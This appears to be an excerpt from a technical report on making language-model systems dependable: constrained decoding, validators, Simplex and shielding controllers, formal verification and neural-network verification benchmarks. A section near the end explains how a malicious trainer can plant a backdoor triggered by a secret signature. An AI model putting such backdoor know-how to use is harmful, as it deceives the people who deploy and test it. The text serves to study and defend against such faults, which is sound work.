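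Calculating *c* exactly requires checking every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it by generating many answers and recording how much probability the mask removed. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program on 1,000 samples per grammar to predict it. On database queries and logical expressions, their method reduced the distortion (measured by KL divergence) to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long.

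### Coverage and speed

The format is guaranteed only if the engine fully supports the schema. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six engines on most of them. These are the shares of schemas for which some of the engines produced valid output:

| Schemas | No mask | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
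| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| 30 to 100 fields | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| 100 to 500 fields | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

OpenAI's engine ran with the company's own model, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others. It rejected most of the larger schemas but rarely produced invalid output for those it accepted. Other engines accepted more schemas but didn't enforce every rule. In the official test suite for the schema language, XGrammar allowed invalid records in 38 of 45 categories and Guidance in one. These engines have changed since, but developers should still check the finished record with a separate program.

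*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models extracted data from 35 long or complicated documents. When the prompt described the schema, 51% of the outputs were valid. With the providers' constrained modes turned on, this fell to 37%, largely because the providers rejected some schemas. No model produced a valid record for a financial schema with 369 fields in either mode. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer current.

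Masking can be fast. Li and colleagues report that XGrammar-2 adds no more than 6% to the total time of a function call. Guidance can make generation faster, because it skips the model when the schema permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next field. Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token on function calls with Guidance, compared with 15.4 for the model alone.

Masks can take much longer to compute when the grammar is complicated. On a subset of the database language SQL, *GRID* (2026) found that XGrammar computed half of the masks in 72 microseconds or less, but the slowest 1% took over 25 milliseconds each. For whole programming languages, *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) measured about 0.3 seconds per token in XGrammar. It proposes a method up to 700 times as fast as the best existing engine.

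### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether constraints harm reasoning. The most striking evidence of harm comes from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested three small models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a calendar task, one of these models got 91.5% of meetings right when the prompt asked for the format, and 48.0% when software enforced it. Almost all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, and a calendar program would have accepted the record.

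Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is usually not to blame. Suppose the model has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer, and the schema permits the right one. Let *Z* be the product, over the tokens of the right answer, of the total probability of the tokens that the mask permits at each step. Then

P(right answer with mask) = P(right answer without mask) / *Z*.

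Since *Z* can't exceed 1, the mask can't make the right answer less likely. In tests with eleven open models, masks matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that also ruled out impossible answers, for example by requiring exactly eight letters.

This is consistent with the distortion that Park and colleagues found, because Nguyen and colleagues count a badly formatted answer as wrong. In the toy format, a model that picks digits at random produces a valid string ending in 1 with probability 8/32, or 25%, and masking doesn't change that. Discarding invalid strings and trying again would raise it to 8/17, or 47%. Masking is therefore no worse than accepting whatever the model writes, but it can be much worse than retrying.

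Ray's calendar result is harder to explain, since every record was valid even without enforcement. A mask that permitted those records exactly as the model wrote them could not have made them less likely. Something else probably differed between the two tests. The prompt may have changed, or the mask may have required a particular spacing or field order, which a program that checks finished records usually ignores.

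Simply asking for a format seems to cause much of the harm. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that adding the request to the prompt lowered the accuracy of six open models by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and that masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, although one did much worse when software enforced formats other than JSON, which the refund record uses.

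Both sides recommend letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), writing an unconstrained draft first raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that switching to constrained output too early cut the reasoning short and lowered accuracy on such problems by over 30%.

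A schema also limits what the model can report. If a customer writes about two kettles and the record has room for one, the model has to leave one out.

### State machines and validators

A valid record still has to lead to the right action. When an agent decides its own next step, it may pay a customer before checking the order. A state machine takes this decision away from the model. The programmer lists the possible states, and ordinary code moves between them:

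| State | What the model decides | What the code does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Date, price and whether the item worked | Finds the order, compares the price and calculates the refund | Confirm or clerk |
| Confirm | Whether the customer accepts the amount | Checks that the answer is yes or no | Pay or clerk |
| Pay | Nothing | Checks the day's total and sends the money | Done or clerk |

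Nothing the model writes can move the assistant directly from Read to Pay. A tester can confirm this by replacing the model with a stub and trying every kind of decision in every state. The model's decisions still need testing on a sample of messages, but each is now a small question with a definite answer.

The code that compares the price is a validator, which accepts or rejects the model's output by a fixed rule. Validators can check facts that a schema can't express, such as whether the shop has an order from that date. Suppose the model gets 90% of records right, and a validator passes all of these and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the software retries until the validator accepts a record, and each attempt is independent, the share of wrong records falls from 10% to 0.02/0.92, or 2.2%. The validator can't detect the remaining errors. For example, order records don't show whether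 the kettle ever worked, so more retries would not correct a mistake in that field.

The shop can no longer automate conversations that its programmers didn't plan for. A customer who wants a new kettle instead of a refund has to wait for a clerk, even if the model could easily have arranged the exchange.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Control engineers have a stricter version of this design, the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work Sha published in 2001. It has a complex, unverified controller that performs well, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

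A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the system could reach by the next check is recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state will therefore be in a recoverable state at every check. It stays safe whatever the complex controller does, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody understands.

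Suppose a network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The module must brake for a stationary obstacle once it is within 27 metres, or slightly earlier if the network could speed up in the meantime. A rule that waited until 20 metres would brake too late to avoid hitting the obstacle.

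The switching rule is usually the hardest part. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates every position a vehicle could reach over a short period. It switches to the fallback if any of those positions overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. This works only if the vehicle's sensors detect the obstacle and the calculation finishes in time to prevent a collision. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design a new rule for each application.

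The other requirement is a safe fallback. Engineers normally verify the fallback in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. A fallback also tends to perform worse than the controller it replaces. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. They developed a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after a failure.

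Shielding applies the same idea to single actions. A shield checks each proposed action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that could lead to an unsafe state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines shielding with Simplex switching so that a learned controller can act only while these checks allow it.

A shield works well for the refund assistant. To keep refunds within €500 a day, code adds each proposed refund to the day's total and sends the case to a clerk if the sum exceeds the limit. Waiting for a clerk is a safe fallback, and the code can calculate the total exactly before any money moves. The limit therefore holds even if a fraudster takes complete control of the conversation. But the shield doesn't guarantee that any individual refund is right.

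Neither condition holds for much of what language models do. No known program reliably recognises every false promise in a chatbot's reply, so a shield can't block them all. And if someone asks a chatbot for help in a medical emergency, refusing to answer may be as dangerous as answering badly.

### A program that runs without the model

Some decisions don't need a model at all. Once the assistant has extracted the date, the price and whether the item worked, a few lines of code can calculate the refund:

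```
days = message_date - date
if not worked and days <= 365:  refund = price
else if days <= 30:             refund = price
else if days <= 60:             refund = price / 2
else:                           refund = 0
```

The model still has to work out that "just after Easter" means early April, that the kettle cost €40, and that it never worked. A tester can check these answers against labelled messages. They can test the code separately with cases around 30, 60 and 365 days, and those tests remain valid when the shop changes its model. If the price is in the order record, the code can look it up there instead of relying on the model.

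Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared this division of work with two others on a harder task, answering questions about a program's source code. Answering them takes a query in a specialised language. The models either wrote the query themselves, filled in a fixed record from which ordinary code built the query, or worked as agents that chose their own tools. These are the shares of attempts that returned the right result:

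| Model | Wrote the query | Filled in a record | Worked as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | 43% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 70B | 30% | 55% | not available |
| Qwen 7B | 32% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 8B | 30% | 35% | 15% |

The agents also used about eight times as many tokens. The smaller models gained little from the record because they often filled it in incorrectly. The study used only 20 questions and older models. Narasimhan wrote the query-building code to cover all 20, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a question the record can't express.

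The shop can have a model write the refund code too. A programmer describes the rule, the model writes the program, and testers check it. The shop then freezes that version and runs it without the model. The same record always produces the same refund, and each calculation costs almost nothing. A model asked to calculate every refund could make a new mistake each time, whereas a mistake in the program stays in one place until someone finds and corrects it.

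sklar.rocks' *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), by Steven Sklar, defends this way of working. Sklar used to think that varying output made language models unsuitable for precise software, but now argues that only the result has to be exact. Two programmers given the same task also write different programs, and both programs may be right. Sklar recommends having models write tested tools that agents can then call, so that fewer steps depend on the model.

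This argument holds as long as the check rejects every wrong program. A weak check will accept some, and running the process again may produce a different wrong program. The four refund tests at 30, 31, 60 and 61 days were convincing only because the tester could assume the code had three simple branches. A program that stored the four expected answers and returned zero for every other day would also pass. Someone therefore has to read the code or test it much more widely, and rerun the tests whenever the model writes a new version.

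Frozen code is also less flexible than a model. It can't interpret "just after Easter". Unless someone has written an exception, it will apply the 60-day limit to a customer who was in hospital on day 60, a problem that a model or a clerk might have noticed.

### Proofs from an author nobody has to trust

Formal verification can show that a program meets its specification for every input, while tests cover only some inputs. Someone writes the specification in a precise logical language, and the program's author supplies a proof that the program meets it. A checker then confirms that every step of the proof follows from the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, though finding the proof may take great ingenuity. A user who trusts the checker doesn't need to trust the author, even if the author is an unreliable language model.

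Language models are getting better at this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver finds many of the proof steps, 44% in Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language and proof checker also used by mathematicians. The tasks differed between languages, so the percentages don't rank the languages exactly. Adding a plain English description to the specifications made no significant difference. On a separate set of Dafny tasks, in which models only had to supply the proof, the best result rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

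The same split between author and checker works for mathematics. If a model writes a proof in Lean, anyone can run the checker on it without knowing how the model found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what mathematicians intend, but this is usually far less work than following a long proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker compares a program only with its specification. Suppose the shop requires the following of its refund program:

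```
requires  days >= 0 and price >= 0
ensures   0 <= refund <= price
```

The first line states what the program may assume, and the second states what it must guarantee. As in property-based testing, a program that always returns zero satisfies conditions this loose, and the proof is trivial. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program can meet it by returning an empty list. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

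A specification can even place no constraint on the program. If someone mistypes the first line as `days < 0 and days > 30`, no number of days meets the assumption. Every program then satisfies the specification because no input can make it fail, so the checker correctly accepts the proof.

The most dangerous mistake is a specification that looks complete but contains an error or leaves out a case. If the shop's lawyer writes 45 days instead of 30, a model can still prove that its program follows the 45-day rule for every customer. If nobody mentions faulty items, the program will provably match the specification but pay €20 for the kettle when the shop owes €40.

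Testers can look for such mistakes by testing the specification. They can check that at least one realistic input meets its assumptions, and that it rejects answers they know to be wrong, such as €20 for the faulty kettle. They can also try to prove that it permits only one refund for each input, which would expose the specification that allows zero. These checks can't find a rule that everyone has forgotten.

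Verification is therefore most useful when the specification is much shorter than the program. A sorting program may be long and heavily optimised, but two sentences are enough to specify it. A complete specification of the refund rule would be about as long as the code, so a programmer could make the same mistake in both. Changing the rule also means changing the specification and usually writing a new proof, so verification suits rules that rarely change.

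A proof that the refund code is correct covers only what happens after the model has filled in the record. If the model records "just after Easter" as a date in May, the verified program will correctly calculate a refund based on that wrong date.

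## Proving properties of the network itself

A proof about the refund code can't correct a date that the model misread. But a trained model is also a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so researchers try to prove things about that arithmetic directly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. Given a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

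*f*(*x*) ∉ *S* for every *x* in *X*.

The set *X* can contain infinitely many inputs. If the statement is false, the verifier should find a counterexample, meaning an input in *X* with an unsafe output.

### Two neurons by hand

Many networks use the function that replaces negative values with zero, ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Suppose a shop has a tiny network for discounts. The customer asks for a share *x* of the price, between 0 and 1, and the network grants

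*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

The shop wants to prove that *y* is never negative, since a negative discount would be a surcharge. It also wants to know the largest possible discount.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower limit on their difference is 0 − 0.5 and the upper limit is 1 − 0, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1. These limits are correct but too wide to prove that *y* ≥ 0, because the method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same *x*. For *y* to be −0.5, *x* would have to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second.

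The verifier can split the problem at 0.5, where the second neuron switches on:

| *x* | First neuron | Second neuron | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Neither half allows a negative value, so the proof is complete. The upper limit of 1 is still too high, but keeping *x* as a symbol corrects this. Both neurons are on in the second half, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 there, and the largest discount is therefore exactly 0.5.

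A verifier can also keep the symbols without splitting, by enclosing each bent function between two straight lines. For *x* from 0 to 1, the second neuron is never below *x* − 0.5 and never above 0.5*x*. Subtracting these lines from *x* gives

0.5*x* ≤ *y* ≤ 0.5,

which proves both properties at once.

Calculating such limits layer by layer is called bound propagation. One version uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In an example from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), an input between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5*ε*. In the discount network, *x* − 0.5 becomes 0.5*ε*, with the same *ε*, so the common part cancels when the verifier subtracts. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the method is sound if the enclosure at every step contains all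 the true values. The network is safe if the enclosure contains nothing unsafe. Because the enclosure may also contain impossible values, an overlap with the unsafe set proves nothing either way.

Straight lines worked perfectly for two neurons, but in larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up. Verifiers then use branch and bound. They calculate limits for the whole problem and, if these are too wide, divide the input range or split the problem into two cases, one with a neuron on and one with it off. They repeat this for each part until they have proved every part or found a counterexample. Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so *n* of them can produce 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases.

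### Aircraft that must not collide

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 hidden neurons, while earlier specialised tools could handle only about 20. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In the prototype, 45 small networks replaced a lookup table, which reduced the memory needed from over 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a bad instruction between the tested points.

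Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron, considering its two possible cases separately, only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to avoid splitting on the rest, so the program rarely came near the theoretical maximum of 2<sup>300</sup> cases.

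The program proved that all 42 networks to which the property applied never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on four more. The program also found an input for which one network contradicted the lookup table, a fault that engineers had already noticed in simulations.

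Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of verification is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can check this condition:

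1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C))).

The result for each condition is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise, so the sum over *n* conditions reaches *n* only if all of them hold. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. This concerns the hardest networks, and practical ones are often much easier to verify.

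### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties are now part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 verifiers solved all 186 of these problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds. It combines branch and bound with bound propagation on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of its lines, which can tighten the limits a lot. In the discount example, zero is also a valid lower line for the second neuron, and using it lowers the upper limit to only 1.

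The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
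| Classifying photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying photographs with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify. Some of its problems let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain multiplications and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, also left out those that a simple method could already solve.

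The 94% depends on the choice of problems. The sentence classifiers, with only 4,000 parameters, make up almost a third of the total, and without them the share falls to 91%. The teams that build verifiers also proposed many of the problems and voted on which ones to include in the main track.

Some reported proofs may also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but the organisers usually discover a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but Ladner and colleagues warn that these problems may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. Eventually, the organisers want verifiers to supply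 proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

### What a robustness proof covers

In most of the image problems, the verifier has to prove robustness, meaning that no change of up to *ε* in each pixel value alters the network's label for a particular photograph. A network that labels every photograph "cat" meets this requirement, so researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of images for which the network's label is both correct and proven robust.

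Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this often makes them less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 reached only 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

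The proof also covers only small changes to the chosen photographs. A self-driving car's network could pass every such check and still fail on a photograph taken in fog, because fog changes many pixels by far more than 8/255.

### Exact arithmetic and rounded numbers

Many verification methods treat a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the deployed network rounds its results. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's output never exceeds 1.005, and for one input the output is the sum from the earlier BF16 example. The exact sum is 1.0043, but the deployed network may get 1.0078, which exceeds the limit even though the proof is correct for exact arithmetic.

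The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 to deal with such borderline cases. They now run each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of one program. If the output breaks the property without any tolerance, the counterexample overrides other verifiers' proofs. If the output falls short of breaking it by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample gets its points, but the proofs stand. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program also rounds its numbers.

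Verifiers can also make rounding errors. Reluplex measured its accumulated error and restored its original equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee soundness. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Engineers can allow for the deployed network's rounding with a safety margin. If the exact output stays below 1.005 and rounding adds at most 0.004, the deployed network's output stays below 1.009. The rounding bound has to hold for every order in which the server might add the numbers. A server like Vosti would make that easier to establish by keeping the order fixed, though Vosti's proof covers repeatability, not what the network computes.

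### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives robustness certificates for networks that are too large for bound propagation, because it only needs to run the network. The software adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and one answer has probability *p* under this noise. The smoothed answer then stays the same for any change to the input shorter than

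*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

The formula holds because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. In the worst case, moving the input by a distance *r* lowers the answer's probability from *p* to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − *r*/*σ*), where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. If *r* is less than *R*, this probability stays above one half and the answer doesn't change. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.64. In a small photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, one value could change by almost 0.64, or every value by about 0.011, without changing the answer.

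The software has to estimate *p* from samples, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 3/*n* rule gives a *p* of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and *R* is 1.37. A million copies in full agreement would raise *R* only to about 2.3, so certifying larger distances soon requires far more copies.

The certificate applies to the smoothed system, not the original network. Every answer takes many runs, and noise strong enough to give a useful *R* can also hide details that the network needs. NNV, a verifier that came fifth in the competition, uses conformal prediction to provide a different kind of probabilistic guarantee for larger networks.

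### The distance to current language models

Words can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 0.011, so verifying a text classifier requires another way to define nearby inputs. The competition's sentence problems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Software based on a language model converts a sentence and several rewordings into points with 30 coordinates each. The verifier has to show that a small classifier gives the same label to every point in the smallest box containing the converted points. One set of sentences consists of ways to ask a chatbot whether it is human.

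α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Many of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and the language model that produced the embeddings is not part of the proof at all.

Other researchers verify whole sequence models against synonym swaps. Symbolic bounds are not always better in practice for this task. In one set of tests in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), interval arithmetic certified 38.5% to 59% of documents for models trained with this kind of proof in mind. A symbolic method that used straight-line bounds but started from looser ranges certified 9% to 48%.

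*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the internal values of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, could move when the embeddings of all the words in a prompt vary slightly. By the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the way to the nearest different token, so a region of that size contains no text other than the original prompt.

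For layers after the first, their main results also rely on an error estimate from samples, enlarged by a safety factor. This is weaker than a full proof, although a search for counterexamples in 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model found none. They also describe a looser bound that needs no sampling. For the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, one sample took about 45 minutes.

Large current models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and memory is one obstacle to verifying them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard verifiers keep all the weights and the coefficients of the lines on one graphics processor. They adapted two techniques from model training to spread this data over several processors, as described in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

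More memory doesn't solve the other problems. Uncertainty about the first tokens a chatbot writes carries over to all the later ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible texts of 20 tokens. For most tasks, nobody can write down the property to be proved. The shop wants its assistant to extract the date the customer bought the kettle, but no formula over tokens defines which messages mean "7 April". Păsăreanu and colleagues had the same difficulty with pictures of red traffic lights.

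### Explanations that shorten a proof

Branch and bound treats a network's weights as arbitrary numbers. If researchers know how the network solves its task, they may be able to prove more with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tried this on single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

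Suppose the model receives four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on all 64<sup>4</sup> inputs, about 17 million, would establish its exact accuracy, but each additional number would multiply the work by 64. Suppose researchers then find that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can measure how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 64<sup>2</sup>, or 4,096, ordered pairs. It can then combine these measurements with a check of the copying step to calculate a lower limit on accuracy.

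The limit holds even if the explanation is incomplete, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. So a poor explanation gives a low limit or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations of how models work.

The worst-case assumptions are also the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. Parts of the weights follow no pattern that researchers can describe, and the worst-case errors assumed for those parts compound from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to use estimates of typical errors instead, which would no longer give a strict proof. The models they studied also lacked the layers in which ordinary language models do much of their computation. They learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the models worked.

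Work in 2026 has mostly aimed at smaller claims about parts of a model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer that handles one task and uses a solver to check claims about it over a finite set of inputs, such as the claim that it gives the same answers as a proposed explanation.

Zhang and colleagues examined attention heads in GPT-2's first layer. A head determines which other tokens the model uses when it processes a given token. Earlier researchers had identified two of the heads as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each of these two heads would keep its main target if the embeddings moved by up to 0.0005. They could prove it on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. Looking at single inputs had not shown how much the two heads differed in this respect.

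### Faults that tests can't find

When a network is too large to verify, even extensive testing can miss a serious fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a secret signal. The signal can depend on a digital signature, which is easy to check but practically impossible to produce without a secret key. To find the backdoor by testing, someone without the key would have to forge a signature, which no feasible number of tests can achieve under standard cryptographic assumptions.

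The model is then like the combination lock that opens on only one sequence, but with far too many sequences to try.

The result concerns black-box tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. A verifier also has the weights, and a sound one will never certify a network with such a backdoor as safe. But it would probably run out of time without finding the secret signal, and it also runs out of time on many harmless networks. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some simple types of model, even full access to the weights and training data doesn't reveal the backdoor.

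These backdoors are constructed deliberately, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary training produces equally well-hidden faults. A buyer can reduce the risk by controlling the training or using randomised smoothing. A smoothing certificate rules out any trigger that changes the input by less than *R*, whatever the weights contain, but a larger trigger could still work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

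Even a complete proof about a network's outputs would not show what happens when someone acts on them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving properties of an AI system's effects on the world. This requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

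Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they want developers to have to show that a system is safe, so that regulators don't have to show that it is dangerous.

Critics object that nobody can write a good enough world model or specification for open-ended settings. A model of a braking car needs a few equations, but a model of a general assistant would have to cover how millions of people respond to its advice. "Harm" also has no agreed mathematical definition. If the world model leaves out something important, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid, much as a refund program can be verified against the wrong rule.

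Supporters of the approach reply that the world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can allow for more possibilities than will occur, or assign probabilities to several rival models. The specification can forbid particular disasters without defining everything people value. AI systems could help write the world model and the specification, and people could check the results. Developers could also start with narrow uses, such as controlling a power grid, for which engineers already have good models.

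This reply is convincing for narrow uses, but fewer properties can be proved when the world model allows for more possibilities. Suppose the shop's world model allows for the possibility that customers may lie about anything. The shop can't prove that its assistant pays out only what the shop owes, because no record shows whether the kettle ever worked. If the model instead treats customers as honest, the proof may succeed, but it won't apply to a fraudster. The shop can prove the daily limit of €500 either way, because ordinary code enforces it.
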